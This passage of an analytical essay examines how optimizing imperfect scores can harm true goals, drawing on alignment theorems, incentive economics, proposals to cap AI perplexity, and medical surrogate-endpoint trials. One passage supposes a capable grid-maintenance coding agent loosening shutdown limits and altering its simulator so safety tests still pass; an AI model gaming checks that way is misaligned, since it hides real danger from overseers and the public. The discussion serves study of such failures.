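- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present.

Fully optimizing the score pushes every feature it omits to its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, the result can't be the best one available, and if Actual Balance holds, it is worse than doing nothing. Both patients satisfy Minimal Balance, since the best plan leaves them with 3.32 points of comfort. Only the first satisfies Actual Balance, because no plan without comfort is worth more than 4.25, while doing nothing is worth 6 for her and 4 for the second patient.

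These conditions also require much less of a person's preferences. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better or worse than others. Neth notes that this ranking can have gaps. A patient who can't choose between a clear head and a painless knee can still prefer staying as she is to living in the worst possible pain.

Harm follows almost immediately from Actual Balance, however. By the theorem, comfort falls to its floor, and by the condition, any state with comfort at its floor is worse than the current one. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on showing that the condition holds in real cases.

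Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. Each feature is like a person with a claim on the budget, and the best state is like a fair settlement among them. A fair settlement would give something to at least one of the people absent from the negotiation. But the analogy assumes that each feature has a serious claim, which is the point in dispute. In the example of pain relief and convenience, the best plan gives convenience nothing. Minimal Balance is plausible when the clinic omits pain, but much less plausible when it omits something that matters little to patients.

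Neth supports Actual Balance by appealing to Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until we know why somebody put it there. If things are already reasonably well arranged, a radical change that ignores part of what matters will probably make them worse. This argument fits a patient who has spent years arranging her life around a bad knee, but it fits badly when the patient's current state is terrible. Someone having a heart attack should accept an hour without comfort in order to survive, so Actual Balance fails in her case, and a score that counts only survival may be what she needs.

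Much also depends on what the system can do, because that determines where the floor is in practice. A system that can only suggest a weekly plan can make a patient tired and sore, but it probably can't bring her comfort close to the worst imaginable level. Suppose the clinic forbids any plan that takes comfort below 2.5. Maximizing fitness would then leave the first patient at about (3.84, 2.5), with a true value of 6.34, which is better than her start even though the score still omits comfort. If the same system could also change her medication or book operations, maximizing fitness could leave her worse off than she started, even if the score stays the same.

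These results describe where optimization ends but not how quickly it gets there. Neth considers Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to count on being dead before the trouble starts. That is reasonable, but a clinic that will use its score for one year needs to know what will happen during that year. In the table, the patient is better off than at the start until she has given up a whole point of comfort. The theorems also allow a route that harms her at once, by cutting comfort before using the spare budget. A clinic that stopped early or changed its score along the way might never reach the end that the theorems describe.

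### Scores that omit nothing

The theorems so far concern scores that leave out a feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers scores that include every feature but give them the wrong weights.

Suppose the clinic in the two-feature example now counts both features but gives fitness *a* times the weight of comfort, although the patient values them equally. The system settles where 2^x = *a* × 2^y. With *a* = 3, the first patient ends at about (3.91, 2.32), with a true value of 6.23, so she is still better off than at the start. With *a* = 4, she ends at (4, 2) and has gained nothing. Any larger error harms her, and from *a* = 19 the system takes away all her comfort, as if the score had omitted it. So a rough weight can be far better than none, since the clinic in this example can be wrong by a factor of almost four and still do some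 good.

A state is efficient if nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. Maximizing a score that rises with every feature always leads to an efficient state. But Cross and colleagues proved that for any efficient state, including the one people like least, some score of this kind leads to it or very close to it. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its score rises with both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers. Such a score can still be highest when the system serves as many cheap meals as possible and nobody is satisfied.

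Their other results concern scores that are right in almost every case. Suppose an AI system controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A score that agrees exactly on the first three settings but gives the crash a 1 is right for three of the four settings, and a system that maximizes it will crash the trains. When the possible states form a continuous range, Cross and colleagues proved that no test of average agreement, however strict, can exclude such a score. The score can match people's values almost everywhere and still reach its maximum in a tiny region around the worst state.

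The paper says that this spike isn't a natural shape for a score, and that its results show only that such scores exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating how likely that is would require knowing which scores training tends to produce.

### How much information a safe score needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about the true goal a score must contain for a very capable system to maximize it safely.

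They define a catastrophe as an expected value below some threshold between two reference points. The upper point is the best a system can do with no information about the world or the goal. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower point is the result when a highly capable system maximizes a goal unrelated to the true one. They expect this to be far worse, because such a system could rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. The definition is milder than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because if we set the threshold at the upper point, any result worse than the untrained robot's counts.

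Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a change accepted. A very capable agent, scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests, might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This could eventually cause a huge blackout.

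The main theorem sets a minimum for the information in a safe score:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might face. If the chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest one. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability roughly equal to the value of pursuing an unrelated goal.

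Suppose an acceptable outcome for the patient is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. Only one conceivable outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, and the clinic wants an acceptable outcome at least half the time. The distance from a coin with a 50% chance of heads to one with a 0.1% chance is about 4 bits. If the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to produce any given outcome, the score needs at least 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 bits.

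The factor of 1,000 arises because the clinic has to choose the score before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. In effect, the system goes down the list of outcomes from the highest score to the lowest and takes the first one it can achieve. On average it goes through about 1,000 of them, so the clinic needs good outcomes all the way down that part of the list.

The minimum applies whether the designer makes the score by writing code or collecting ratings, because a message can't contain more information than its length allows. A doctor who picks the better of two plans provides at most one bit, so the clinic would need at least 4,000 such choices, which is manageable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be more information than anyone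 could supply.

### Which assumptions do the work

The enormous figure depends most on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. The clinic then couldn't infer anything about one outcome from another, so it would have to learn separately about a plan with 5,000 steps a day and one with 5,001. Real goals aren't like that, and reward models are useful only because people's judgments about one case carry over to similar ones.

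Marklund and colleagues know this and proved a second version, in which outcomes are grouped so that all outcomes in a group have the same value, but the groups are still independent of one another. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this may barely help, because similar outcomes will tend to be possible or impossible together, in which case a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a system may have almost no chance of producing one exact record of a patient's next year, down to each heartbeat, and still have a good chance of producing some year in which she walks without pain. If it could reach each group half the time, 1/p would be 2 instead of a billion.

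The estimate in terabytes is also doubtful. It measures the size of a full description of one outcome, whereas D depends on how hard it is to pick out an acceptable one. The two are similar only if acceptable outcomes are a tiny share of all conceivable outcomes. That may well be true if the conceivable outcomes include endless streams of random data, but a system could probably rule out most of those from its general knowledge of the world.

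The theorem doesn't allow for this, because it also assumes that what is possible in the world is unrelated to what people want. In practice the world contains many clues to what people want, since they built much of it to suit themselves. A system that had never received a rating could infer from the existence of knee surgeons that people dislike knee pain.

Finally, the theorem applies to a system that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed score based only on outcomes. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further training, so it may not be maximizing anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might still behave like a maximizer. The theorem also doesn't cover a system whose score the designer can correct while it runs.

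### Why a light push can still help

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a score is allowed to contain, some score within that limit lets the system do better than it could with no information, as long as the system optimizes it with the right, limited amount of pressure. They limit the pressure by penalizing KL distance from the starting behavior. The result requires only that the plans that looked equally good beforehand sometimes differ in true value.

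The score in the proof is a very small multiple of the true value plus random noise. A light push toward higher scores makes each plan more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below average. The change in average true value therefore depends on the covariance between score and true value across the starting plans, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The noise averages out and leaves the small multiple of the true value, so the covariance is positive and a light enough push helps.

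The theorem shows that a helpful score exists, but the clinic's score may not be one. If plans with higher scores tend to be worse for patients, even slight pressure to raise the score does harm. The clinic's old records can't rule this out, because they compare different patients rather than different plans for the same patient. Even when the score is good, the theorem doesn't show how hard to push for a higher one or how much there is to gain, which may be very little if the score only weakly reflects patients' health.

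## Why can more precise measurement make the gap worse?

Measuring more precisely often helps when a score only weakly reflects patients' health. When the clinic chose the best of 100 plans from predictions with random errors, cutting the variance of those errors from 1 to 0.25 raised the chosen plan's benefit from 1.77 to 2.24. But economists, philosophers and AI researchers have described cases in which a more precise score leads to worse results on the true goal. In most of these cases, people rely more on the score once it is precise, even though it still omits the same things.

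### How much to pay for a score

In the simplest economic model of performance pay, precision only does good. Suppose the clinic pays a nurse a fixed wage plus b for each unit of recorded work. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the clinic, and an effort of e costs her e²/2 in fatigue. She works until one more unit would tire her more than it pays, which happens at e = b. But the records contain random errors with variance v, so her pay is partly luck. If r is her aversion to risk, that luck costs her the equivalent of r·b²·v/2. Together, the clinic and the nurse gain

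b − b²/2 − r·b²·v/2

This is highest when

b = 1/(1 + r·v)

With r = 1 and v = 1.25, the best b is 0.44. With perfect records, v is 0 and the best b rises to 1, so the nurse receives the full value of her extra work. A more precise measure should get more weight, and the two of them gain more in total.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same rule for jobs whose tasks don't interfere with one another, then show what changes when tasks compete for the worker's time. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so paying for scores gives teachers a reason to neglect those.

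The corrected rule subtracts the value of whatever the worker gives up. Suppose an hour spent on basic skills or creative work is worth 1, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of creative work. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the best weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a test error of 1.25 and simple assumptions about the teacher's costs, it is 0.26. A more accurate test therefore justifies a bigger bonus, but only up to a weight of 0.5. If each extra hour on basic skills displaced a full hour of creative work, the best weight would be zero however accurate the test was.

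Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result about a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor is content to work a set number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail, so he follows the homeowner's instructions. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives him a reason to spend every hour on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if he doesn't mind risk. This result depends on the contractor having no preference between speed and detail. A builder who took pride in his work would probably still attend to detail if offered a small bonus for speed.

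The fast-food industry offers some evidence. Around 1990, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profits, even though sales were presumably recorded just as accurately in both. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee owns the business and so has a reason to protect its long-term value, whereas a salaried manager with a sales bonus might let it run down. The pattern fits their theory, though ambitious people may also be more likely to buy a franchise.

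### A nurse with ten hours

A small example shows how precision can do harm. Suppose the nurse has 10 hours to divide between charted care, c, which she enters in the records, and listening to patients, l, which she doesn't. The clinic pays her b for each hour of charted care. She also finds listening rewarding, though each hour less so than the last, and chooses her hours to maximize

b·c + 2√l

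The true benefit to patients is √(c·l). It is zero if she does only one of the two tasks and highest, at 5, if she spends five hours on each. She stops listening at l = 1/b², when another hour would give her less satisfaction than the bonus is worth.

Suppose the clinic now sets b with the single-task rule, 1/(1 + r·v), as if charted care were her whole job. In the table, r = 1 and the records improve step by step.

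| Error variance of the records | Bonus b | Hours listening | Hours of charted care | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.44 | 5.06 | 4.94 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 3.0 |

The first improvement in the records helps patients, because the bonus had been so small that she did too little charted care. Each later improvement makes patients worse off, because the errors had accidentally preserved the time she spent listening. Perfect records serve patients no better than the worst ones did.

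A manager who knew that listening mattered would keep the bonus near 0.45 however good the records became. Patients would still get a benefit of 5.0, and better records would make the nurse's pay depend less on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer who can measure an activity without error can get any amount of it he wants without exposing the worker to risk. The clinic's mistake was to want nine hours of charted care, because it followed the single-task rule and relied too much on a precise score.

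### Distortion and risk

The economist George Baker separated these two faults of a measure in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Risk is the random variation in the measure. Distortion is the difference between the mix of activities that raises the measure and the mix that creates value. Baker treats each mix as a direction, so the distortion is the angle θ between them. If the employer chooses the best weight for the measure, then in a simple version of the model the gain is proportional to

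cos²θ / (1 + r·v)

If the directions match, cos θ is 1. If they are at right angles, it is 0 and the measure is useless. Greater precision reduces v but does not change θ.

Suppose the clinic could judge the nurse by how her patients are doing a year later. This measure covers everything she does for them, so cos θ is 1, but it depends so heavily on luck that r·v is also 1. The formula gives 0.5. Charted hours don't depend on luck, so r·v is 0, but suppose their cos θ is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.36, so the noisy measure is better.

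Employers often face this trade-off because the easiest way to make a measure less noisy is to narrow it. A company's share price reflects nearly everything its chief executive does, but it also reflects outside events such as wars and changes in interest rates. Sales in one division depend less on outside events but leave out most of the chief executive's job. The hospital software had the same fault, because it predicted patients' costs, which hospitals can measure to the dollar but which were the wrong thing to predict.

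### Searching further with a better score

Random error can also limit an AI system by hiding the effects of small changes. The patient in the earlier example started with 3 points each of fitness and comfort, a true value of 6, and lost all her comfort to a system that maximized her fitness. If the system instead changed her plan in steps and kept a change only when her measured fitness clearly rose, it could reject small changes that improved her fitness because random error hid the gains.

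Suppose each fitness reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The clinic averages several readings under each plan and accepts a change when the gain is at least twice the standard deviation of the difference between the averages. The number of readings it needs per plan is 2 divided by the square of the gain.

| Change to the plan | Gain in fitness | Readings needed | True value afterwards |
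|---|---|---|---|
| Use the spare time and energy | 0.58 | 6 | 6.58 |
| Give up one point of comfort | 0.42 | 12 | 6.00 |
| Give up a second | 0.17 | 70 | 5.17 |
| Give up the last | 0.08 | 329 | 4.25 |

With ten readings per plan, the clinic can detect only the first change, so it stops at a true value of 6.58. If it buys a device with a tenth of the error, it needs a hundredth as many readings to detect the same change. Ten readings are then enough to detect all four changes, and the patient ends at a true value of 4.25, below her starting value of 6.

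This protection is unreliable because it depends on the harmless change being the easiest to detect, as it is here. If the harmful changes had the largest effect on the score, the clinic would miss the good changes in the noise and adopt the harmful ones. Noise also gives little protection against a system that tries whole plans at once. Going straight from the first plan to the last raises fitness by 1.25, which the clinic could detect with two readings of each, even with the old device.

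Machine learning has a well-known version of this problem, called overfitting, in which better optimization of a proxy can harm the goal. A developer wants a neural network to do well on new cases but has to train it on a fixed set of examples, so performance on those examples serves as the proxy. At first the network improves on both. If training continues, it can keep improving on the examples while getting worse on new cases, and more efficient training can bring it to that point sooner.

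Overfitting is a weaker argument against precision, however. Much of what an overfitted network has learned is random error in its examples, so more accurate examples usually help, though not if every example omits the same thing. Making a network more powerful doesn't always worsen overfitting either, since networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples often do well on new cases.

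### When people adopt the number as their goal

In the example, the nurse never stops caring about listening. She listens less to earn the bonus, and she would go back to listening if the clinic dropped it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone with rich values that are hard to state enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over her decisions. For example, a woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthier, and a year later she wants steps instead. Taking away the reward might not restore her old values, because she no longer sees what she has given up as a loss.

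Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) suggests why people might be especially likely to stop asking questions when they see a precise number. Nobody can think about a question forever, so people use the feeling of having understood it as a signal to stop. A clear presentation can produce that feeling whether or not they have understood anything. If a patient tells her doctor that she is "better in some ways", the doctor will probably ask which ways, but a doctor who reads that her health score is 75.3 may well move on without asking.

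Something similar can happen to a whole organization. David Manheim, who later worked with Garrabrant on the four kinds of Goodhart's law, argues in *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016) that when an organization hasn't worked out what it wants, its strong metrics become its goals. If one manager at the clinic reports that the average score is up 20 points and another says that patients seem lonelier, the first will probably get the budget unless the clinic has already agreed that loneliness matters.

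Value capture has a reasonable defense. People can easily neglect a vague value while believing they live up to it. A man who has believed for ten years that he values his health, but has never exercised, might benefit from becoming obsessed with his step count. People can also adopt a number knowing that it is crude, as they do with points in a game, and a shared number helps strangers work together. This defense seems strongest for people who can still ignore the number when their knee starts to hurt. It is weaker when an institution chose the number to suit thousands of people, which is one of Nguyen's main complaints. A patient can also set a clear goal of her own, such as walking to her daughter's house.

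Accounting researchers have run experiments on a related habit they call surrogation, which means acting as if a measure were the thing it measures. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler asked people to play managers carrying out a company's strategy. People were more likely to treat a measure as the strategy itself when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several. In a 2013 study by the same researchers, people who had helped to choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. That fits Manheim's argument, since someone who chose a goal presumably has a firmer idea of what it is. But the researchers varied pay and involvement, not precision, so these experiments support only indirectly the idea that a more precise number is more likely to be mistaken for the goal.

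### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a very precise number, to limit how capable AI systems become. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it, mainly through reinforcement learning, on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better for both.

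In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements and argued that the industry should use perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits" based on perplexity "and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

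Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure, while many benchmarks have become obsolete as models improved. It can also reveal small changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses of 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But some of this precision may be illusory. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement.

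The same graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. Anyone watching only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, taken from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,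 which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by about 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Measuring the loss to another decimal place wouldn't have helped, because the models became different after the stage that the loss measures. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Losses from different companies aren't comparable, since each company uses its own data and units.

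Kaplan's second objection, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose the loss is in nats per word, and a company has its model reserve 2.7% of the probability at every step for a symbol that never appears. Every real word gets 2.7% less probability, so the loss rises by 0.027. That would raise GPT-4.5's loss from 0.876 to 0.903, level with o3's. The company could then remove the symbol before using the model, which would be no weaker than before.

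An auditor would probably notice that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, mention an even cruder one, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. They worry more about changes that a company might have an honest reason to make, such as dividing text into different units or training the model to predict several words at once. Auditors might not agree on whether these count as cheating.

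The third objection resembles the nurse's problem. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting pretraining, the stage companies can measure precisely, might therefore speed up work on the stage that worries Kaplan more.

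Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov isn't sure it would. The estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both pretraining and later training. Under a limit, they would move people and computers to later training, which would make the limit less effective. But later training may eventually need better pretrained models to build on, which would make the limit more effective.

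Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is decisive against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki also asked for other measurements, and listed progress outside pretraining among the challenges for his proposal. Larsen and colleagues analyzed the simple version, with no other measurements, and still thought it would be good, though worse than some alternatives. They argue that an incomplete limit can still slow things down and that the industry could amend it later. They also think perplexity, being a concrete number, is harder to game than a rule that lets a company write its own case for why its model is safe.

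They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods they weren't allowed to use. If the limit were later relaxed, or a company broke it, progress could jump. They think the delay would probably be worth this risk. So the disagreement is partly about how much effort would move into reinforcement learning and how dangerous that would be, and nobody has tested either.

Kaplan would rather track the capabilities of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These seem closer to what both companies say they worry about. They are also harder to measure precisely than loss, so regulators would face Baker's trade-off between distortion and risk.

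### When precision helps and when it harms

Someone who knows what a score omits can't end up worse off by making it more precise. If the clinic did better with the old, noisy records, it could recreate them by adding random numbers to the new ones. This argument fails if the clinic can't stick to its decision. A manager might intend to keep the bonus at 0.45 but give in when the owners see perfect records and demand that she use them.

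For a clinic that trusts its score completely, Baker's model gives an exact condition. Scale the units so that the best mix of effort has a value of 1 per unit, and let the clinic set b = 1/(1 + r·v), as if there were no distortion. After subtracting the nurse's effort and risk, the gain is

(cos θ − ½) / (1 + r·v)

More precise measurement increases the score's effect, which is a net benefit if cos θ is above ½ (an angle of less than 60 degrees) and a net harm if it is below ½. Reducing r·v from 1 to 0 raises the gain from 0.15 to 0.30 when cos θ = 0.8, but increases the loss from 0.10 to 0.20 when cos θ = 0.3. A clinic that knew θ would choose a smaller bonus and come out slightly ahead even when cos θ = 0.3.

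This version of the model assumes that each hour of a given activity is worth the same to patients, however many hours they have already had. When an hour's value does depend on how many came before, more precision can help at first and then harm, as it did with the nurse. Patients gained while better records moved the bonus toward 0.45, and began to lose once it passed that level. With r = 1, the bonus reaches that level at an error variance of √5 − 1, or about 1.24. If the clinic had kept the bonus fixed, better records wouldn't have changed the nurse's hours.

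A more precise score lets a system that searches through plans find changes it would otherwise miss. Precision helps if those changes improve patients' health on average, but it can do harm if they use up something the score omits. The clinic can't learn which is happening by taking more readings, so it has to find out how its patients are doing.

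## What happened when medicine aimed at numbers?

Medicine has unusually good evidence on whether improving a number helps patients, because researchers sometimes randomly assign which patients doctors will treat to improve it, and then count the deaths. The number is often a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or bodily measure that stands in for survival or well-being. Surrogates save time because a drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, while finding out whether it prevents deaths may take thousands of patients and several years.

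In each of the three trials below, doctors moved the number they were targeting. A relative risk of 1 means the treatment made no difference to deaths, and the range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, the values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trial | What the treatment changed | Patients | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths in the comparison group | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
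| CAST, 1989 | Suppressed irregular heartbeats | 1,455 | 56 | 22 | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
| ACCORD, 2008 | Blood sugar measure of 6.4%, against 7.5% | 10,251 | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |
| SPRINT, 2015 | Systolic blood pressure of 121, against 136 | 9,361 | 155 | 210 | 0.73 (0.60–0.90) |

### Irregular heartbeats

Some people have extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

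The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, recording their heartbeats with a portable monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only those patients went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned each to the drug or a placebo. So the drug could reduce the number of extra beats in every patient in the comparison. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died within an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients those two drugs.

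The full count, published in 1991, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and they occurred even though patients' heart monitors had shown an improvement. Fainting, heart failure and new nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had little warning.

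*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied this result too widely, to people with heart conditions that the trial didn't cover. This criticism seems fair, because the 1989 report left open whether the finding held for other patients, and a drug that harms one group may be safe in another.

### Prentice's condition

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good surrogate. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it, the outcome must be independent of the treatment among patients who have the same surrogate value and the same background characteristics. Leaving out the background characteristics, we can write this as

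P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment she had must not change our estimate of her chance of dying. Any effect the treatment has on deaths must therefore show up in the surrogate.

Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is much weaker than this. Suppose half of all heart attack patients have extra heartbeats. Within a year, 8% of that half die and 3% of the other half die, so 5.5% die overall. A new drug suppresses the extra beats in everyone who has them, so a doctor who relied on the correlation would expect the overall death rate to fall to 3%.

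That forecast could be wrong because the extra beats are only a sign of a scarred heart. The drug would then remove the beats but leave the scar, and 5.5% of patients would still die. Or the extra beats might cause the additional deaths, but the drug might be toxic and add 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, so that 8% die. The correlation in the original records is equally strong in both cases. Both cases fail Prentice's condition, because among patients without extra beats, 3% of the untreated die, compared with 5.5% or 8% of the treated.

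In CAST, patients given the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo. If the extra beats had been only a sign of disease and the drugs had only suppressed them, both groups would have died at the same rate. So the drugs must have caused harm themselves, although the researchers couldn't say how.

Checking Prentice's condition requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same patients, and anyone who has all three has already run the long trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that passes the test for one drug may also fail for the next, which may have different side effects. Athey and colleagues suggest combining several short-term measures into a forecast of the long-term outcome, and building a library of combinations that have worked before. When they tried this on a job training program in California, the forecast from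 the first year and a half of results came close to the program's measured effect over nine years. That is encouraging for job training, where most of the later effects probably come through early employment and earnings, but a drug can do harm that none of the early measures record.

Regulators still approve many drugs based on surrogates, especially for cancer, where the surrogate is often whether a tumor shrinks. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu and colleagues looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval in the United States from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. Nobody had shown either benefit for the other 26, though some of those may also help patients.

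### Blood sugar

The standard measure of blood sugar in diabetes is glycated hemoglobin, the share of hemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects the average blood sugar level over the past few months. People with type 2 diabetes who have higher readings have more heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which tested whether lowering the reading to normal would prevent these events.

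The patients were 62 years old on average, with a typical reading of 8.1%, and had either heart disease or risk factors for it. Doctors aimed for a reading below 6.0% in one randomly chosen group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other. After three and a half years, the researchers abandoned the stricter target because more patients in that group had died, about one extra death for every 95 patients. Slightly fewer patients in the stricter group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352 against 371), but chance could explain that difference.

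The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST, since the range for the relative risk only just excludes 1. Nobody has found a clear cause. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common under the stricter target, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it accounted for few of the deaths. The extra risk seems to have been confined to patients whose average reading stayed above 7% despite the intensive treatment. The harm may have come from intensively treating patients whose blood sugar wouldn't come down, rather than from low blood sugar itself. But these patients weren't a random group, and they may have been sicker to begin with.

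*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reports that, after adjusting for patients who switched treatments, the intensive treatment was protective. This adjustment requires assumptions about why patients switched, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The adjusted result also doesn't measure the overall effect of aiming for 6%, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to set that target. That effect includes everything doctors do to reach 6% and what happens to patients who can't keep it up.

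According to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*, two more trials with ambitious targets, ADVANCE and VADT, found less damage to small blood vessels but no clear effect on heart attacks and strokes. In a British trial, UKPDS, patients who had received intensive treatment did have fewer heart attacks and strokes in the years after the trial ended. Researchers often attribute the difference to the stage of the disease, because UKPDS patients had just been diagnosed with diabetes, while those in the other three trials had lived with it for years. If they are right, a target that helps patients early in the disease can harm them later.

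### Blood pressure

SPRINT tested two targets for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings), which the clinic's health score includes. Its patients were at least 50 years old, with a systolic pressure of 130 or more and a raised risk of heart disease, but without diabetes. Doctors aimed for a reading below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. Patients with the lower target took an average of 2.8 drugs, compared with 1.8 in the other group, and more than half of them still didn't reach it.

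The trial ended early, after about three years, because the lower target was clearly better. It prevented about one death for every 90 patients. Trials that stop when the results look good tend to overstate the benefit, for much the same reason that the highest of several estimates is usually too high. But the result held up well. *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* later gave a relative risk of death of 0.75, with a range of 0.61 to 0.92.

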